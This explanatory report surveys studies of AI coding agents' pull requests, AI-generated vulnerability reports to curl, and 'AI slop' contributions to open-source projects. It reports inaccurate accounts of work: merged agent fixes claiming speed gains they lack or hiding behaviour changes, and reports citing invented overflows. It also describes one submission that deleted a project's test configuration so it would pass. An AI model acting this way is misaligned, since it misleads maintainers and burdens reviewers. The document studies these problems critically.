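Peralta and colleagues read 353 rejected pull requests to find out why they failed. In 36 percent, they found signs that the agent's code was at fault, such as failing tests or a reviewer's comment that the change didn't work. Another 31 percent failed for workflow reasons: the change duplicated another, someone had replaced it, it was only a test, or it had gone stale. In the remaining 33 percent, they found no indication of the reason.

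The researchers conclude that rejection rates greatly overstate agent error. This is partly right, but the size of the overstatement depends on how one counts the third of rejections that have no visible reason. Among rejections with a visible reason, 53 percent were the agent's fault, and there is no way to know whether the unexplained ones divide the same way. Faulty work accounted for 48 percent of Codex's rejections in the sample and 24 percent of Devin's, where workflow reasons were more common.

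Rejected performance fixes come with even less explanation. Qi and colleagues found no stated reason for 61 percent of 480 rejections, and 37 percent closed within a day without a comment from any person. Stated reasons included errors or regressions (8 percent), a design the maintainers didn't want (6 percent) and doubt about whether the change helped (6 percent). Devin closed 37 of its own pull requests with a standard message about inactivity. Those count as rejections, although often nobody had left any sign of having looked at the work.

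According to *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026), Alam and colleagues (2026) found that agents' bug fixes most often went unmerged because tests failed or another pull request had already solved the problem. The second reason is not evidence that the code was bad.

### Other agents do much of the reviewing

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) counted review comments on AIDev's subset of 33,596 agent pull requests, which date from before August 2025. Of these, 61 percent had no recorded review. Of the 12,975 with a review, agents alone reviewed 59 percent, people alone 10 percent, and both 31 percent. A person therefore visibly took part in reviewing only 16 percent of all the pull requests.

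This low overall figure mostly reflects the projects where agents work, many of which record little human review of any pull requests. In repositories with both kinds of author, a person took part in reviewing 30 percent of all agent pull requests and 31 percent of all human ones, including those that got no review. Agent pull requests in these repositories were slightly more likely than human ones to get some kind of review.

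Agent and human pull requests do get different kinds of attention. Among pull requests that were reviewed, people alone reviewed 25 percent of the human ones but only 8 percent of the agent ones. About a quarter of human comments on agent work were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2 percent on human work. Duma and colleagues counted only recorded discussion, so their figures leave out maintainers who read the code carefully and approved it without writing anything.

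The counts can also err in the other direction, because an AI review may appear under a person's name. Qi and colleagues found that on 220 of 283 agent pull requests in crewAI, the maintainer's account had posted a comment stating that a crew of AI agents had made the review. On 162 of them, it was the only comment from anyone but the author. A similar review without that statement would look like a human one.

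Automated tests are another safeguard that developers don't always use. Cynthia and colleagues divided 1,701 developers into core contributors, roughly the most active fifth, and everyone else. The less active developers were more likely to merge agent work without running any of the project's automated checks.

### Merged changes that don't work as described

Because so many merges take only minutes, some of the merged code is likely to be faulty. Qi and colleagues tested this by rebuilding 30 merged performance fixes and timing the software before and after each change. Eighteen fixes delivered the improvement described, three delivered less than described, and nine brought no significant gain or made the software slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed what the software does in ways missing from the description. One broke a permission check so that a rule for a junior role could override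 permission granted to a senior one.

The tests submitted with these fixes could run on the old code in 28 cases. In 17 of those, they passed even without the fix, so they would not have caught the problem.

Qi and colleagues also reran 23 rejected fixes whose descriptions reported a measurement, and only six delivered at least half of the claimed gain. The samples of merged and rejected fixes were selected and tested differently, so comparing them doesn't establish that maintainers are good at spotting bad fixes. The researchers didn't rerun human fixes, so it is unknown whether people's claims are any more accurate. Both samples were small, and the merged sample favored changes that were easy to build and time.

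*Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) provides a newer and much larger comparison for tests in general, covering 391 Java repositories from the start of 2025 to the end of April 2026. Of the 114,134 merged pull requests in the sample, 18,375 had traces of an agent. Across all repositories, 60.1 percent of agent pull requests changed test code, compared with 59.4 percent of human ones. Within a single repository, and for changes of equal size, the odds of changing tests were 1.65 times as high for agent pull requests as for human ones. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.) This difference doesn't show in the overall figures because projects with different testing habits use agents to different degrees.

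Agents added new tests more often than people did, and modified or deleted existing ones less often. In the 95 repositories that Milanese and colleagues could build, they found no difference in how much of the changed production code the tests covered. Their data are about six months more recent than the data behind any of the merge rates above, but include only merged work, so they can't provide a newer merge rate.

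In *VeeReview*, Dautovi and Wu (2026) tried to measure whether a pull request contains evidence that suits the change, such as an integration test for a changed interface. They compared 1,454 agent pull requests with human ones from the same repositories, using a language model as the judge for most of the measures. Their tool found that agents left fewer changes unchecked than humans did, the opposite of what they had expected. This result is best set aside because the tool agreed with human labels in only 4 to 60 percent of cases, below the 80 percent minimum they had set, and the two human raters barely agreed with each other.

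### Who repairs agent work

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues followed merged agent pull requests for 30 days to see whether they needed fixing. The pull requests came from repositories with at least 500 stars and dated from December 2024 to July 2025. The researchers looked for later fixes that touched the same files, then used human raters and a language model to decide whether each fix corrected the earlier change. File overlap alone suggested that 22.9 percent of the merged pull requests had needed a fix, but the figure fell to 4.5 percent after checking. Studies that rely on overlap alone would therefore overstate the rate about fivefold.

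During a shorter period that both groups shared, 3.7 percent of 2,012 agent merges and 2.3 percent of 4,063 human merges needed a verified fix. Within the same repositories, the odds of needing one were 1.62 times as high for agent merges as for human merges, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.10 to 2.39. The difference is probably real, but the estimate is imprecise because only 74 agent merges and 95 human merges needed fixes. These counts exclude problems that took more than a month to surface and problems fixed in a different file.

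Of the verified fixes to agent work, the same product that did the work opened 70 percent, and people opened 27 percent. Copilot opened 95 percent of the fixes to its own work, and Codex opened 59 percent. The agent may not have noticed the mistake by itself, because a developer may have found the bug and asked for the fix.

This seems to conflict with Sawada and colleagues (2026), who found that people do about 83 percent of the maintenance on files that agents created. But Takerngsaksiri and colleagues count only corrections within a month, while Sawada and colleagues count every later commit to a file, including new features. Both findings can be true if agents do most of the early repairs and people do most of the work that follows.

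### How long the code lasts

Studies disagree on whether agents' code lasts as long as people's before it is changed or deleted. Popescu and colleagues found that, over periods of up to three weeks, lines written by people lasted longer than those of every agent they studied. Xia and Miller, who followed 182 repositories from May 2025 to May 2026, found no significant difference in how soon lines changed, but more bug fixing in the agents' code. Other studies found that code from some agents lasts longer than people's.

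Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, examined whether such studies disagree about the agents or about how to measure. They tracked 854,139 lines that 1,470 agent and 1,332 human pull requests had added to 215 repositories. Developers had merged all the pull requests by the end of July 2025, and the tracking ran until December 31.

The result depends partly on whether each pull request or each line counts once. In the researchers' earlier analysis of this code, with each pull request counting once, 28.0 percent of agent lines and 34.5 percent of human lines had changed by the end of the year. Within the same repositories, agent lines were 0.83 times as likely as human lines to change at any given moment (the hazard ratio). When every line counted once, the difference was no longer significant, because a few huge pull requests outweighed the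 rest.

The results also depend on whether the count includes generated files and third-party code copied into the repository. These files hold about a third of the human lines but under 4 percent of the agent lines, and an update often replaces a whole file. Counting line by line, the share of human lines that had changed was 30.1 percent without these files and 50.3 percent with them, while the agents' share stayed at about 23 percent. Including the files therefore gives agents a large apparent advantage that has almost nothing to do with how well they write code.

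The method of tracking lines also matters. Some tools only check whether the text at a given line number is the same, so they report a change when somebody adds a line above it. Rahman and colleagues checked 299 lines by hand and found that when a tool of this kind reported a change, it was right only 36 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent for a tool that followed each line as it moved.

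To see how their choices affected the conclusions, the researchers ran 88 analyses with different combinations of them. For Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code as a group, almost every analysis found that the agents' code lasted longer than human code, though the size of the difference varied. Copilot contributed the most lines to this group. For Devin, the result of comparisons across repositories depended on whether the researchers treated every line as independent evidence. When they did, 15 of 22 analyses found that Devin's code changed sooner than human code. But one commit often changes many lines in a repository together. When the researchers allowed for that, only three of the 22 still found a difference, no more than they got by shuffling the labels at random. Comparisons within repositories found no difference.

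They also reran the designs of five published studies on their own data, and in each case changing one choice altered the result. Findings about why code was later changed were just as sensitive to such choices. In their earlier study, a rule that searched commit messages for "auth", as a sign of security work, also matched the "Co-authored-by" line that agents add. This mistake nearly doubled the apparent effect of agent authorship on the reasons for later changes.

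Code can go unchanged because it works or because nobody uses it, so longer survival isn't necessarily a sign of quality. Longer survival is also compatible with the higher rate of fixes that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found, since a fix may change three lines of a pull request and leave the other three hundred as they were.

### How accurate the labels are

All these comparisons assume that agents wrote the labeled code and people wrote the rest. In their earlier study, Rahman and colleagues tested the first part of this assumption on 325 merged pull requests that AIDev attributes to agents. One researcher read each and judged who had made its substantive changes. The researcher credited agents in 88.9 percent of the pull requests, working alone in 67.1 percent and with a person in 21.8 percent. Another 6.2 percent were judged to be human work, and the rest were unclear. None of the pull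 requests credited to people was labeled as Devin's. Removing the mislabeled pull requests from the survival analysis changed the hazard ratio only from 0.83 to 0.84.

Among merged pull requests from 2025 with an agent label, the agent did a substantial part of the work in about nine in ten and essentially all of it in about two in three. The audit relied on one person's reading of the public record, which may not show who typed what.

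AIDev's human pull requests are less reliably labeled than its agent ones. From a sample of 200, Rahman and colleagues estimated that ordinary bots had opened 21 percent and that another 5.5 percent showed signs of AI authorship that AIDev had missed. The second figure is close to the 5 percent that Ghaleb found by searching for agent identifiers. Duma and colleagues removed 1,044 of AIDev's 6,618 human pull requests, about 16 percent, because a bot or an AI agent had created them.

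Agent work that left no trace is counted as human, which makes the agent and human groups look more alike than they are. This bias was probably modest in early 2025, but it will be larger in any study that uses unlabeled pull requests from 2026 as its human baseline.

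## AI-written vulnerability reports at curl and other projects

Security reports carry fewer signs of who wrote them than pull requests do, so recipients usually have to guess from the wording whether an AI wrote one. They need to check the claim either way, because a vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker could exploit) is just as dangerous whoever finds it.

The best-documented case is curl, a program and code library for transferring data over the internet, which runs in phones, cars, televisions and servers. Daniel Stenberg, its founder and lead developer, has written about AI-generated reports since January 2024. In 2025 most of them were nonsense. By the spring of 2026 most reports pointed to real problems, but so many arrived that curl's maintainers took a break from handling them for all of July.

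### A plausible report about a flaw that didn't exist

curl began paying for vulnerability reports in April 2019 through HackerOne, a company whose website lets outsiders report flaws privately. By January 2024 the project had received 415 reports, according to Stenberg, in *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*. Of these, 64 described vulnerabilities and 77 were mostly ordinary bugs. The other 66 percent were neither. Bad reports had never been much trouble, though, because maintainers could recognize them quickly. Stenberg's complaint was that language models now made worthless reports look competent.

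Stenberg's main example is a report from December 28, 2023. A HackerOne user with a decent reputation score reported a buffer overflow in curl's code for WebSocket, a protocol for two-way connections. A buffer overflow occurs when a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold, which sometimes lets an attacker run their own code. The report was detailed, in good English, and included a proposed fix. Stenberg thought it looked better than the average first report.

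He read the code three times in 19 minutes, couldn't find the overflow, and asked where it would happen. The answers contained more invented details, and he closed the report that afternoon. The claim was probably convincing because, as a reader's comment under the post explains, it pointed to strcpy, a C function that copies text without checking whether it fits. Careless use of strcpy is a well-known cause of overflows, but curl's code had already checked the length before copying.

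The reporter could have proved a real overflow with one input that triggered it. To reject the claim, Stenberg had to convince himself that no input could trigger an overflow, so he had to read the code around the suspicious line too. The proposed fix didn't help him decide, because a person can write a sensible-looking fix for a problem that doesn't exist.

A report from that autumn took much less time. It said that details of an unpublished vulnerability had leaked, but it mixed up facts from older vulnerabilities. The sender mentioned using Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, which made the mistake easier to recognize.

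### The form, the bans and the surge of 2025

In May 2025 somebody reported a security problem in a curl function that doesn't exist. This led Stenberg to add a question to the HackerOne form asking whether the reporter had used AI, according to heise's *cURL maintainer*. Anyone who said yes could expect a lot of follow-up questions. He also said that curl would instantly ban people who sent AI slop, the maintainers' term for AI-generated contributions that take more effort to review than they are worth. "We are effectively being DDoSed," he wrote in a post quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, comparing the reports to an attack that floods a server with traffic.

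Stenberg said in a talk covered by LWN, a news site for Linux and free software, that the form asking about AI use worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting to it. Reporters had a reason to lie, since admitting AI use brought extra questions and the team couldn't check a denial. Bans failed because people could open a new account the next day. Public shaming discouraged some reporters, but not enough.

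By early July 2025, about 20 percent of the reports curl had received that year were AI slop and about 5 percent had turned out to be vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025). Before 2025, more than 15 percent had been vulnerabilities. Obvious slop doesn't fully explain the drop, because without it the valid share would still have been only about 6 percent. Most of the remaining reports were wrong or unimportant but not recognizably AI-generated. Stenberg called the bad ones "human slop" and suspected that many of them also involved AI.

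The same tools were also starting to produce good reports. In May, heise quoted Stenberg as saying that the project had not yet seen a valid security report made with AI help. In his *Daniel's week* email of December 13, 2025, Stenberg wrote that three curl vulnerabilities were awaiting publication and that researchers had found all three with AI tools. That week curl received six reports on HackerOne, of which two were clearly slop and one was real. The next week it received twelve, several of them slop and none confirmed, but in his December 20 email Stenberg also mentioned a stream of good reports, some of which arrived by email and so are not in HackerOne's figures. In the last week of the month, one of nine reports was real. By then reporters almost always used AI, and Stenberg wrote in his December 27 email that one report was 736 lines long.

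### Cheap to send, expensive to check

Bug bounty programs normally don't charge people for reports that turn out to be wrong. This works reasonably well as long as writing a convincing report takes skill and time, but a chatbot removes most of that effort. curl's rewards ran from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. Stenberg told LWN's audience that this was why everyone who submitted a report claimed the flaw was critical.

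Suppose someone can produce a report in ten minutes, with a one in 200 chance of earning the smallest reward, $500. The expected return is $2.50 per report, or $15 an hour, and the chance of a larger reward adds to it. These odds are invented, but they show that a person can rationally send reports that are almost always wrong.

The burden on curl was much greater. In July 2025 Stenberg estimated that each report occupied three or four of the security team's seven members for 30 minutes to three hours each. That comes to 1.5 to 12 hours of work per report. If 15 percent of reports are valid, the team spends roughly 10 to 80 hours for every vulnerability it confirms, and if 5 percent are valid, 30 to 240 hours. The upper figures are surely too high for obvious nonsense, but most of the team did not work on curl full time, and some might have only three hours a week for it.

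Reports also became longer as they got worse, Stenberg said in RedMonk's *How Daniel Stenberg, founder of cURL, is Navigating the AI Onslop*. An outside fund, the Internet Bug Bounty, paid curl's rewards, so the maintainers were running out of time rather than money. The people who took up that time weren't charged for it.

HackerOne lowers a user's reputation score when a project rejects a report, but this does little to deter someone with a new account. Several people suggested a small entry fee, refundable if the report proved valid. Even a few dollars would wipe out the return in the example above. Stenberg decided against a fee because international payments and disputed charges would create more work, and some people who had found real flaws would be kept out. He also doubted that money was the only motive, since many reporters seemed to believe they were helping.

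### The end of the bounty

In January 2026 curl received seven reports within 16 hours, bringing the total for the first weeks of the year to 20. Some of the seven described real bugs, but none was a vulnerability, and Stenberg said working that out took "a good while" (quoted in Briefly's *Curl shutters bug bounty program to stop AI slop*). He ended the bounty on January 31. It had led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid researchers more than $100,000 since 2019 (Stenberg, 2026, *The end of the curl bug-bounty*).

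In its new notice, the project said that a bounty gives people "too strong incentives" to invent problems, according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*. It also warned that it would ban people who sent worthless reports and ridicule them in public. Joshua Rogers, a researcher known for finding bugs with AI, supported ending the bounty, according to etn.se's *cURL removes bug bounties*. The blog post *curl Removes Bug Bounties* notes that by then Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to fixes in curl.

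Stenberg gave two reasons besides AI for the decline. Researchers may have already found the easier flaws during the bounty's first five years, and more reporters were exaggerating minor problems without helping to fix them. He suspected that money was a large part of why curl suffered more than other projects. But HackerOne had compared curl with other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, and the number of reports those projects received had stayed flat or fallen slightly over the previous year. Curl's surge in reports may not have happened without rewards, but rewards can't explain why the other projects had no surge. The difference might be due to curl's fame or the number of devices that run it, though Stenberg left the question open.

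The project also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, and soon regretted it. GitHub sent the full text of confidential reports by email, provided no way to publish the invalid ones, and had no labels for marking reports as slop. On March 1 curl went back to HackerOne, still without paying rewards.

### More reports, and better ones

Far fewer reports arrived in February. In March the number rose again, but the new reports were much better. By April 22, slop was no longer a problem, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026). Reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025, and the share that described real vulnerabilities had returned to its old level.

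| Period | Share of reports that were vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| 2019 to the end of 2023 | 15% (64 of 415) |
| 2025 | Under 5% |
| March and April 2026 | About 15 to 16% |
| 2026, to mid-November | Above 11% |

Ending the bounty may have driven away the people who sent the worst reports, but it doesn't explain why so many good ones arrived. When asked what had changed, Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Better tooling is probably the main reason, since maintainers elsewhere saw the same improvement in the same months. But curl had dropped its rewards and changed its reporting site twice just beforehand, so its figures alone can't separate the effects of those changes from the effect of better tooling.

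By late May curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* that he spent nearly all his days on them and that his wife had for the first time said she was concerned about his hours. A correct report can take more work than a bogus one because the team has to confirm it, write and test a fix, find out which versions are affected, and publish an advisory with a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

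By November 17, Stenberg had counted 81 vulnerabilities confirmed in 2026 (*Actual curl rewrites in rust*), almost as many as the bounty had produced in nearly seven years. The project paid no rewards for them, and nearly all were of low or medium severity.

### What Mythos and other AI scanners found

Some AI findings come from companies that scan curl's code with the project's consent. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it considered too good at finding vulnerabilities to release to the public. Selected organizations could use Mythos through Project Glasswing, and the Linux Foundation helped offer open-source projects access.

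In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) explains that he accepted an offer of access and signed a contract, but never got the access. After weeks of delay, somebody who had access ran the scan for him and sent a report on 178,000 lines of code. It listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl team spent several hours on them and agreed that one was a vulnerability, of low severity. Three others concerned behavior that curl's documentation already described, and the last was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty other bugs, with hardly any false alarms.

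Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mostly marketing. Other AI tools, chiefly AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security, had already led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, and probably a dozen or more CVEs. The comparison puts Mythos at a disadvantage because the earlier tools had easier bugs to find, which the team had since fixed. Stenberg acknowledged this, and that he could judge the model on only one project. He had no doubt that AI tools in general found far more problems than traditional code analyzers.

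Two later scans of curl also found many more bugs than vulnerabilities. The June figures come from Stenberg's email of June 12, 2026, and the November figures from his *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

| Scan | Findings | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos, May 2026 | 5 claimed vulnerabilities, plus about 20 bugs | 1 |
| Trail of Bits, a security firm, working with OpenAI, June 2026 | 22 issues of varying severity | 1 within about a week |
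| Anthropic's OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 45 claimed vulnerabilities, plus 23 bugs | 5 |

OSS Scanner is a service that scans important open-source projects for security flaws. It reported 45 vulnerabilities in curl, of which the curl team confirmed five, judged 36 to be ordinary bugs and rejected three as not bugs. The last report described correct code as a flaw, and its suggested patch would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. So 41 of the 45 findings, or 91 percent, identified something worth fixing, though only 11 percent were vulnerabilities. curl had also recently raised its threshold for calling a flaw a vulnerability, which makes the 11 percent look worse compared with older figures. Stenberg praised the quality of the reports but said they were too long and too often labeled ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities. Because the flaws were so minor, he was considering whether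 curl should stay in the program.

On September 15 Luna Tong of Anthropic had already used the same service to report a much more serious flaw, which let curl go on using memory after releasing it. If somebody uploaded a file to a malicious server, the server could fill that memory with its own data and, under the right conditions, run code on the person's machine. The team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought its next release forward by two weeks, to October 14. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the release fixed 22 vulnerabilities. The flaw Tong reported was the only one of high severity, and curl's first since 2023. Stenberg considered a successful attack unlikely because it required so many conditions, but he praised the report and its working demonstration. In May he had written that AI tools found only new instances of familiar kinds of error.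 This flaw fits that description, because using memory after releasing it is a classic mistake in C programs.

AI companies have their own reasons to publicize such results. AISLE, which sells a scanner, says in a comparison that its system found six curl CVEs and that the tools of OpenAI and Anthropic found none. Stenberg's posts support the broader claim that AISLE's tool finds real flaws in curl. According to AISLE, its co-founder Stanislav Fort has argued that mass use of AI made the typical report worse and the best ones better. That fits curl's experience in late 2025 well, but the typical report has improved since then.

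### How curl handles reports in late 2026

Since the spring, curl has changed its procedure in three ways. The first was the pause in July, which the maintainers called their "summer of bliss". They used it to review pull requests and work on features they had neglected, and Stenberg thought it might be the project's best decision in a long while. When the pause ended, he knew of no harm to users but said it was too early to be certain.

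Since October 26, reporters have had to submit low- and medium-severity flaws as public issues on GitHub, while high- and critical-severity reports stay private on HackerOne. Under the curl disclosure policy, the project still never pays rewards. More than 90 percent of past reports would have been public under the new rule. The team hopes outsiders will help assess reports and check fixes, partly because researchers with AI tools already examine each published fix for similar mistakes. Attackers can also read about a public flaw before most users have the repaired version, but Stenberg accepted this for minor flaws because the team could not keep up otherwise.

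The team has also become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability. AI tools often find strange combinations of options that cause trouble in theory but nobody is likely to use. The team can't ignore all low-severity flaws, because a reporter can appeal to MITRE, the organization that settles disputes over CVEs. One reporter appealed in February 2026 over a flaw that required an illegal hostname and probably an attacker already on the user's machine. MITRE asked the team for its reasoning three times before agreeing in June that no CVE was needed.

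In October Stenberg rejected advice to ignore all AI-generated reports. He no longer calls them slop, since most are accurate, and he argued that ignoring a real flaw because an AI found it would betray curl's users.

### Linux, Node.js and other recipients

Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable releases of the Linux kernel, also noticed less slop and more valid AI-assisted reports in the spring of 2026, according to Briefly's *AI slop got better, so now maintainers have more work*. He warned that smaller teams might struggle with the volume. Curl has far fewer developers than the kernel to share the work.

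When Stenberg asked on Mastodon in April whether others saw the same trend, people from 27 other projects said yes, including Python, Firefox, Django and Git. He called the poll unscientific, and his list can't show how common the trend is because it includes only those who agreed, but it does show that the trend reached very different kinds of software. Stenberg wrote in an email on June 26, 2026 that the encryption library wolfSSL was also struggling with a flood of reports and had just published a release with many security fixes.

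The evidence is less clear for Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser. HackerOne's comparison showed no meaningful rise in Node.js reports up to January 2026. But in HeroDevs' *The AI Security Slop Problem* (March 2026), someone who assesses those reports complained that AI tools were flooding bug bounties and harming genuine researchers. Both could be right, since reports can get worse on average without increasing in number. HeroDevs has an interest in the subject because it sells security support for outdated software.

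### How maintainers judge who wrote a report

Some reporters say that they used AI, as the Bard user did and as companies such as Anthropic and AISLE do when they report findings from their own tools. Otherwise, maintainers have to infer it. In 2025, invented functions and nonexistent overflows were strong clues, but better models seldom make such mistakes. Stenberg now relies on wording, length and unusual detail. He also notices when separate reporters send very detailed duplicates of the same finding, which he thinks people could not have written without AI.

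These clues are better evidence of who wrote the text than of who found the flaw. A researcher may discover a vulnerability by hand and use a chatbot to translate the description into English. Stenberg saw nothing wrong with this in 2024, and worried that maintainers would learn to dismiss such reports on style alone. A person can also rewrite a chatbot's claim in their own words. Even for the WebSocket report, Stenberg wrote that he didn't know for sure whether a language model had produced the replies.

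By October 2026 Stenberg believed that every one of the hundreds of reports from the previous few months had involved AI to some extent. If so, a maintainer who assumes AI use will always be right, but the assumption won't show how much the person checked. Stenberg doesn't describe testing his judgment against reports of known origin, and curl has little reason to do so, because the team needs to know whether the flaw is real and, he says, doesn't care which model found it.

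Most senders have also never reported anything to curl before, many use pseudonyms, and the team doesn't know their employers or countries. When three new accounts send nearly the same report, the accounts may belong to three people using the same model or to one person, and the team can't tell which from the text alone.

curl publishes its HackerOne reports once it has dealt with them, including the invalid ones, and has labeled some as AI slop. Researchers could use this collection to train a detector, but the labels record the team's opinion of each report, and a detector trained on them would learn to reproduce that opinion, along with any mistakes in it.

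## Unwanted AI pull requests and the load on maintainers

Unwanted pull requests are easier to study than private security reports because anyone can see which ones a public project has rejected, and sometimes why. Some maintainers mark pull requests they consider AI slop by changing the title or adding a label, and researchers can search for these marks and count them.

### Pull requests that maintainers called slop

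In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) searched 10,000 popular, long-running GitHub repositories for pull requests with "slop", "ai junk" or "ai spam" in the title, or with a label such as "slop", "ai-pr" or "rejected ai". The search ran to the end of July 2026 and returned 1,959 matches. One of the researchers checked them by hand and removed 173 false matches, including some where "slop" meant something else, leaving 1,786 pull requests by 1,074 authors in 76 repositories. Most authors had only one pull request in the sample, though one had 52.

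The earliest of these pull requests dates from July 2024, and for more than a year very few followed. Contributors opened 13 in September 2025, 50 in October, and 62 in January 2026. The monthly count peaked at 342 in May, then was 327 in June and 335 in July. Part of the rise may reflect a change in vocabulary, because "AI slop" became a common phrase only in 2025. The count also leveled off just as GitHub's figures for agent pull requests began to climb faster, so it is a poor measure of how many pull requests agents submit.

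Most of these pull requests were small. The median one had a single commit, changed two files and added 33 lines, although a few very large ones raise the average to almost 1,800 changed lines. Raskin and colleagues cite a study of 166,884 pull requests from before AI coding tools, in which the medians were also one commit and two files. A maintainer would therefore not be able to pick out a typical AI pull request by size alone.

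Maintainers merged 11 of the 1,786 pull requests (0.6 percent), and 27 were still open when the researchers collected the data. The other 1,748 closed without a merge, half of them within about six hours. The merge rate is weak evidence of how AI-written pull requests do in general, because the researchers' search relied on slop labels, which maintainers seldom put on changes they want.

Only 13.9 percent of the submitters disclosed their use of AI at the start, and another 1.6 percent did so after a maintainer asked. About 4 percent objected to the label or the closure, and some of these denied using AI. Raskin and colleagues relied on the maintainers' judgment and had no independent way to check whether AI wrote the code, so some of the sample may be clumsy work by beginners. Two-thirds of the pull requests linked to an issue, so most were aimed at something the project was already tracking.

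### The reasons maintainers gave

The researchers also read the discussions to find out why maintainers had labeled or closed each pull request. The table gives the most common reasons, and a pull request can have more than one. The last column leaves out the two repositories that supplied the most cases.

| Reason | All 76 repositories | Without the largest two |
|---|---|---|
| None given | 439 | 100 |
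| Broke the project's AI policy | 141 | 90 |
| Change makes no sense | 122 | 99 |
| Looks AI-generated, with no further reason | 117 | 79 |
| Change has no value for the project | 92 | 73 |
| Broke other contribution rules | 88 | 87 |
| Author's profile, such as a new account sending many at once | 82 | 68 |
| Duplicates another open pull request | 76 | 48 |
| No sign of adequate testing | 67 | 64 |
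| Doesn't fix the problem | 64 | 56 |
| Fails to build | 42 | 40 |

A project could automatically check for some of these problems, such as a failed build or a missing test. Recognizing others requires knowing the project well. In one case, the submitter deleted the automated test configuration so that the change would pass.

Raskin and colleagues write that most of the pull requests got no explanation, but their table lists 439 without one, about a quarter. The true share may be higher because some pull requests are missing from the table. Its entries add up to 1,760, including those with reasons posted by bots, but the researchers read 1,779 pull requests.

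Two projects account for 339 of the 439 cases in which maintainers gave no reason. Hugging Face's transformers, a library for running AI models, supplied 454 of the pull requests, and click, a Python toolkit for building command-line programs, supplied 291. Together they make up 42 percent of the sample, while the median repository had between four and five cases. In the other projects, maintainers left about one in ten cases unexplained. The monthly totals could also depend heavily on when the transformers and click teams began to use labels.

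The search found no slop pull requests in the other 9,924 repositories, but some may still have received them, because a project can close unwanted work without a label, block the sender or use words the search didn't cover. Some pull requests also disappear, as seven did after the researchers collected the sample but before they read it. The researchers treat their total as a lower bound and can't estimate how much they missed.

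### More pull requests in 2025, and fewer merged

Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, avoided the problem of labels by looking at all of the roughly two million pull requests and issues in 294 projects from January 2023 to December 2025. Each project had at least 5,000 stars and appeared in a directory of projects with tasks for newcomers.

They fitted a statistical model to the weekly figures for 2023 and 2024 and used it to project what the 2025 figures would have been if the earlier pattern had continued. The table shows how far the actual figures differed from the projection. One-time contributors are people who sent a project exactly one pull request or issue.

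| Contributors | Pull requests per week | Share merged |
|---|---|---|
| All | +6.8% | −1.1% |
| Recurring | +6.9% | −3.5% |
| One-time | +5.8% | −18.2% |

These are relative changes. For one-time contributors, the merged share fell by about nine percentage points, from roughly 50 to 41 percent.

The 6.8 percent comes to about 520 extra pull requests a week, fewer than two per project. Recurring contributors sent about 497 of them and one-time contributors about 25. This split doesn't fit well with the common complaint about strangers who send one change and never return. However, the recurring group may include some of the people maintainers complain about, because somebody who sends a project ten pull requests in an afternoon and never returns counts as recurring.

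The growth was also very uneven. Kibana, a tool for exploring data, averaged 364 pull requests a week in 2024 and 545 in 2025. That increase equals about a third of the extra pull requests across all 294 projects. Afroz and colleagues describe an "ecosystem-wide structural crisis", a strong conclusion to draw when the average rise was modest and so much of it came from one project.

The merge figures are also rough. The estimated drop in the share of pull requests merged is smaller overall than in either group of contributors. That could happen only if the mix of contributors had shifted toward those with higher merge rates, and the mix hardly changed. The researchers modeled each series separately, so the estimates don't have to be consistent with one another.

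To test their method, Afroz and colleagues pretended that the change had come in January 2024. The pull request figures showed no significant jump at that date, which counts in the study's favor. The issue figures did jump, so the study's findings about issues deserve little weight. They did not measure AI use in any of the projects, and they acknowledge that other changes in 2025 could have contributed to the results. They also removed accounts with bot markers in their names, which probably excluded some declared agents.

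### What reviewers describe

Afroz and colleagues also read blogs, Reddit threads and a mailing list for open-source mentors to learn what reviewing this work is like. One person on the list wrote that it felt like doing "free work for robots". *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) analyzed 1,154 posts from Reddit and the programmer forum Hacker News, found in September 2025 by searching for the exact phrase "ai slop". Claude Code assigned themes to the posts, and one of the researchers then checked every assignment and changed 234.

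The most frequent theme, found in 26 percent of the posts with any theme, was the incentives to produce slop, such as cost-cutting and public statistics that reward quantity. Reviewers wrote that they were the first people to look at the code they received. Some felt they were doing the contributor's job, because the contributor used their criticism as the AI's next prompt. One team had six reviewers for 30 pull requests a day.

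Baltes and colleagues searched for complaints and make no claim about how common these experiences are. Many of the posts are also about teams inside companies, where a reviewer can't simply close a colleague's pull request.

*AI Slop and the Software Commons* (2026), by the same researchers, argues that slop creates a tragedy of the commons. In the standard example, each herder gains by adding an animal to a shared pasture, but overgrazing harms everyone who uses it. Here the shared resource is reviewers' time. A contributor who submits unchecked code saves effort and gets credit for a contribution, while reviewers have to find the mistakes. Better models may shorten each review, but as long as a person must check some part of every contribution, the total work grows with the number of contributions.

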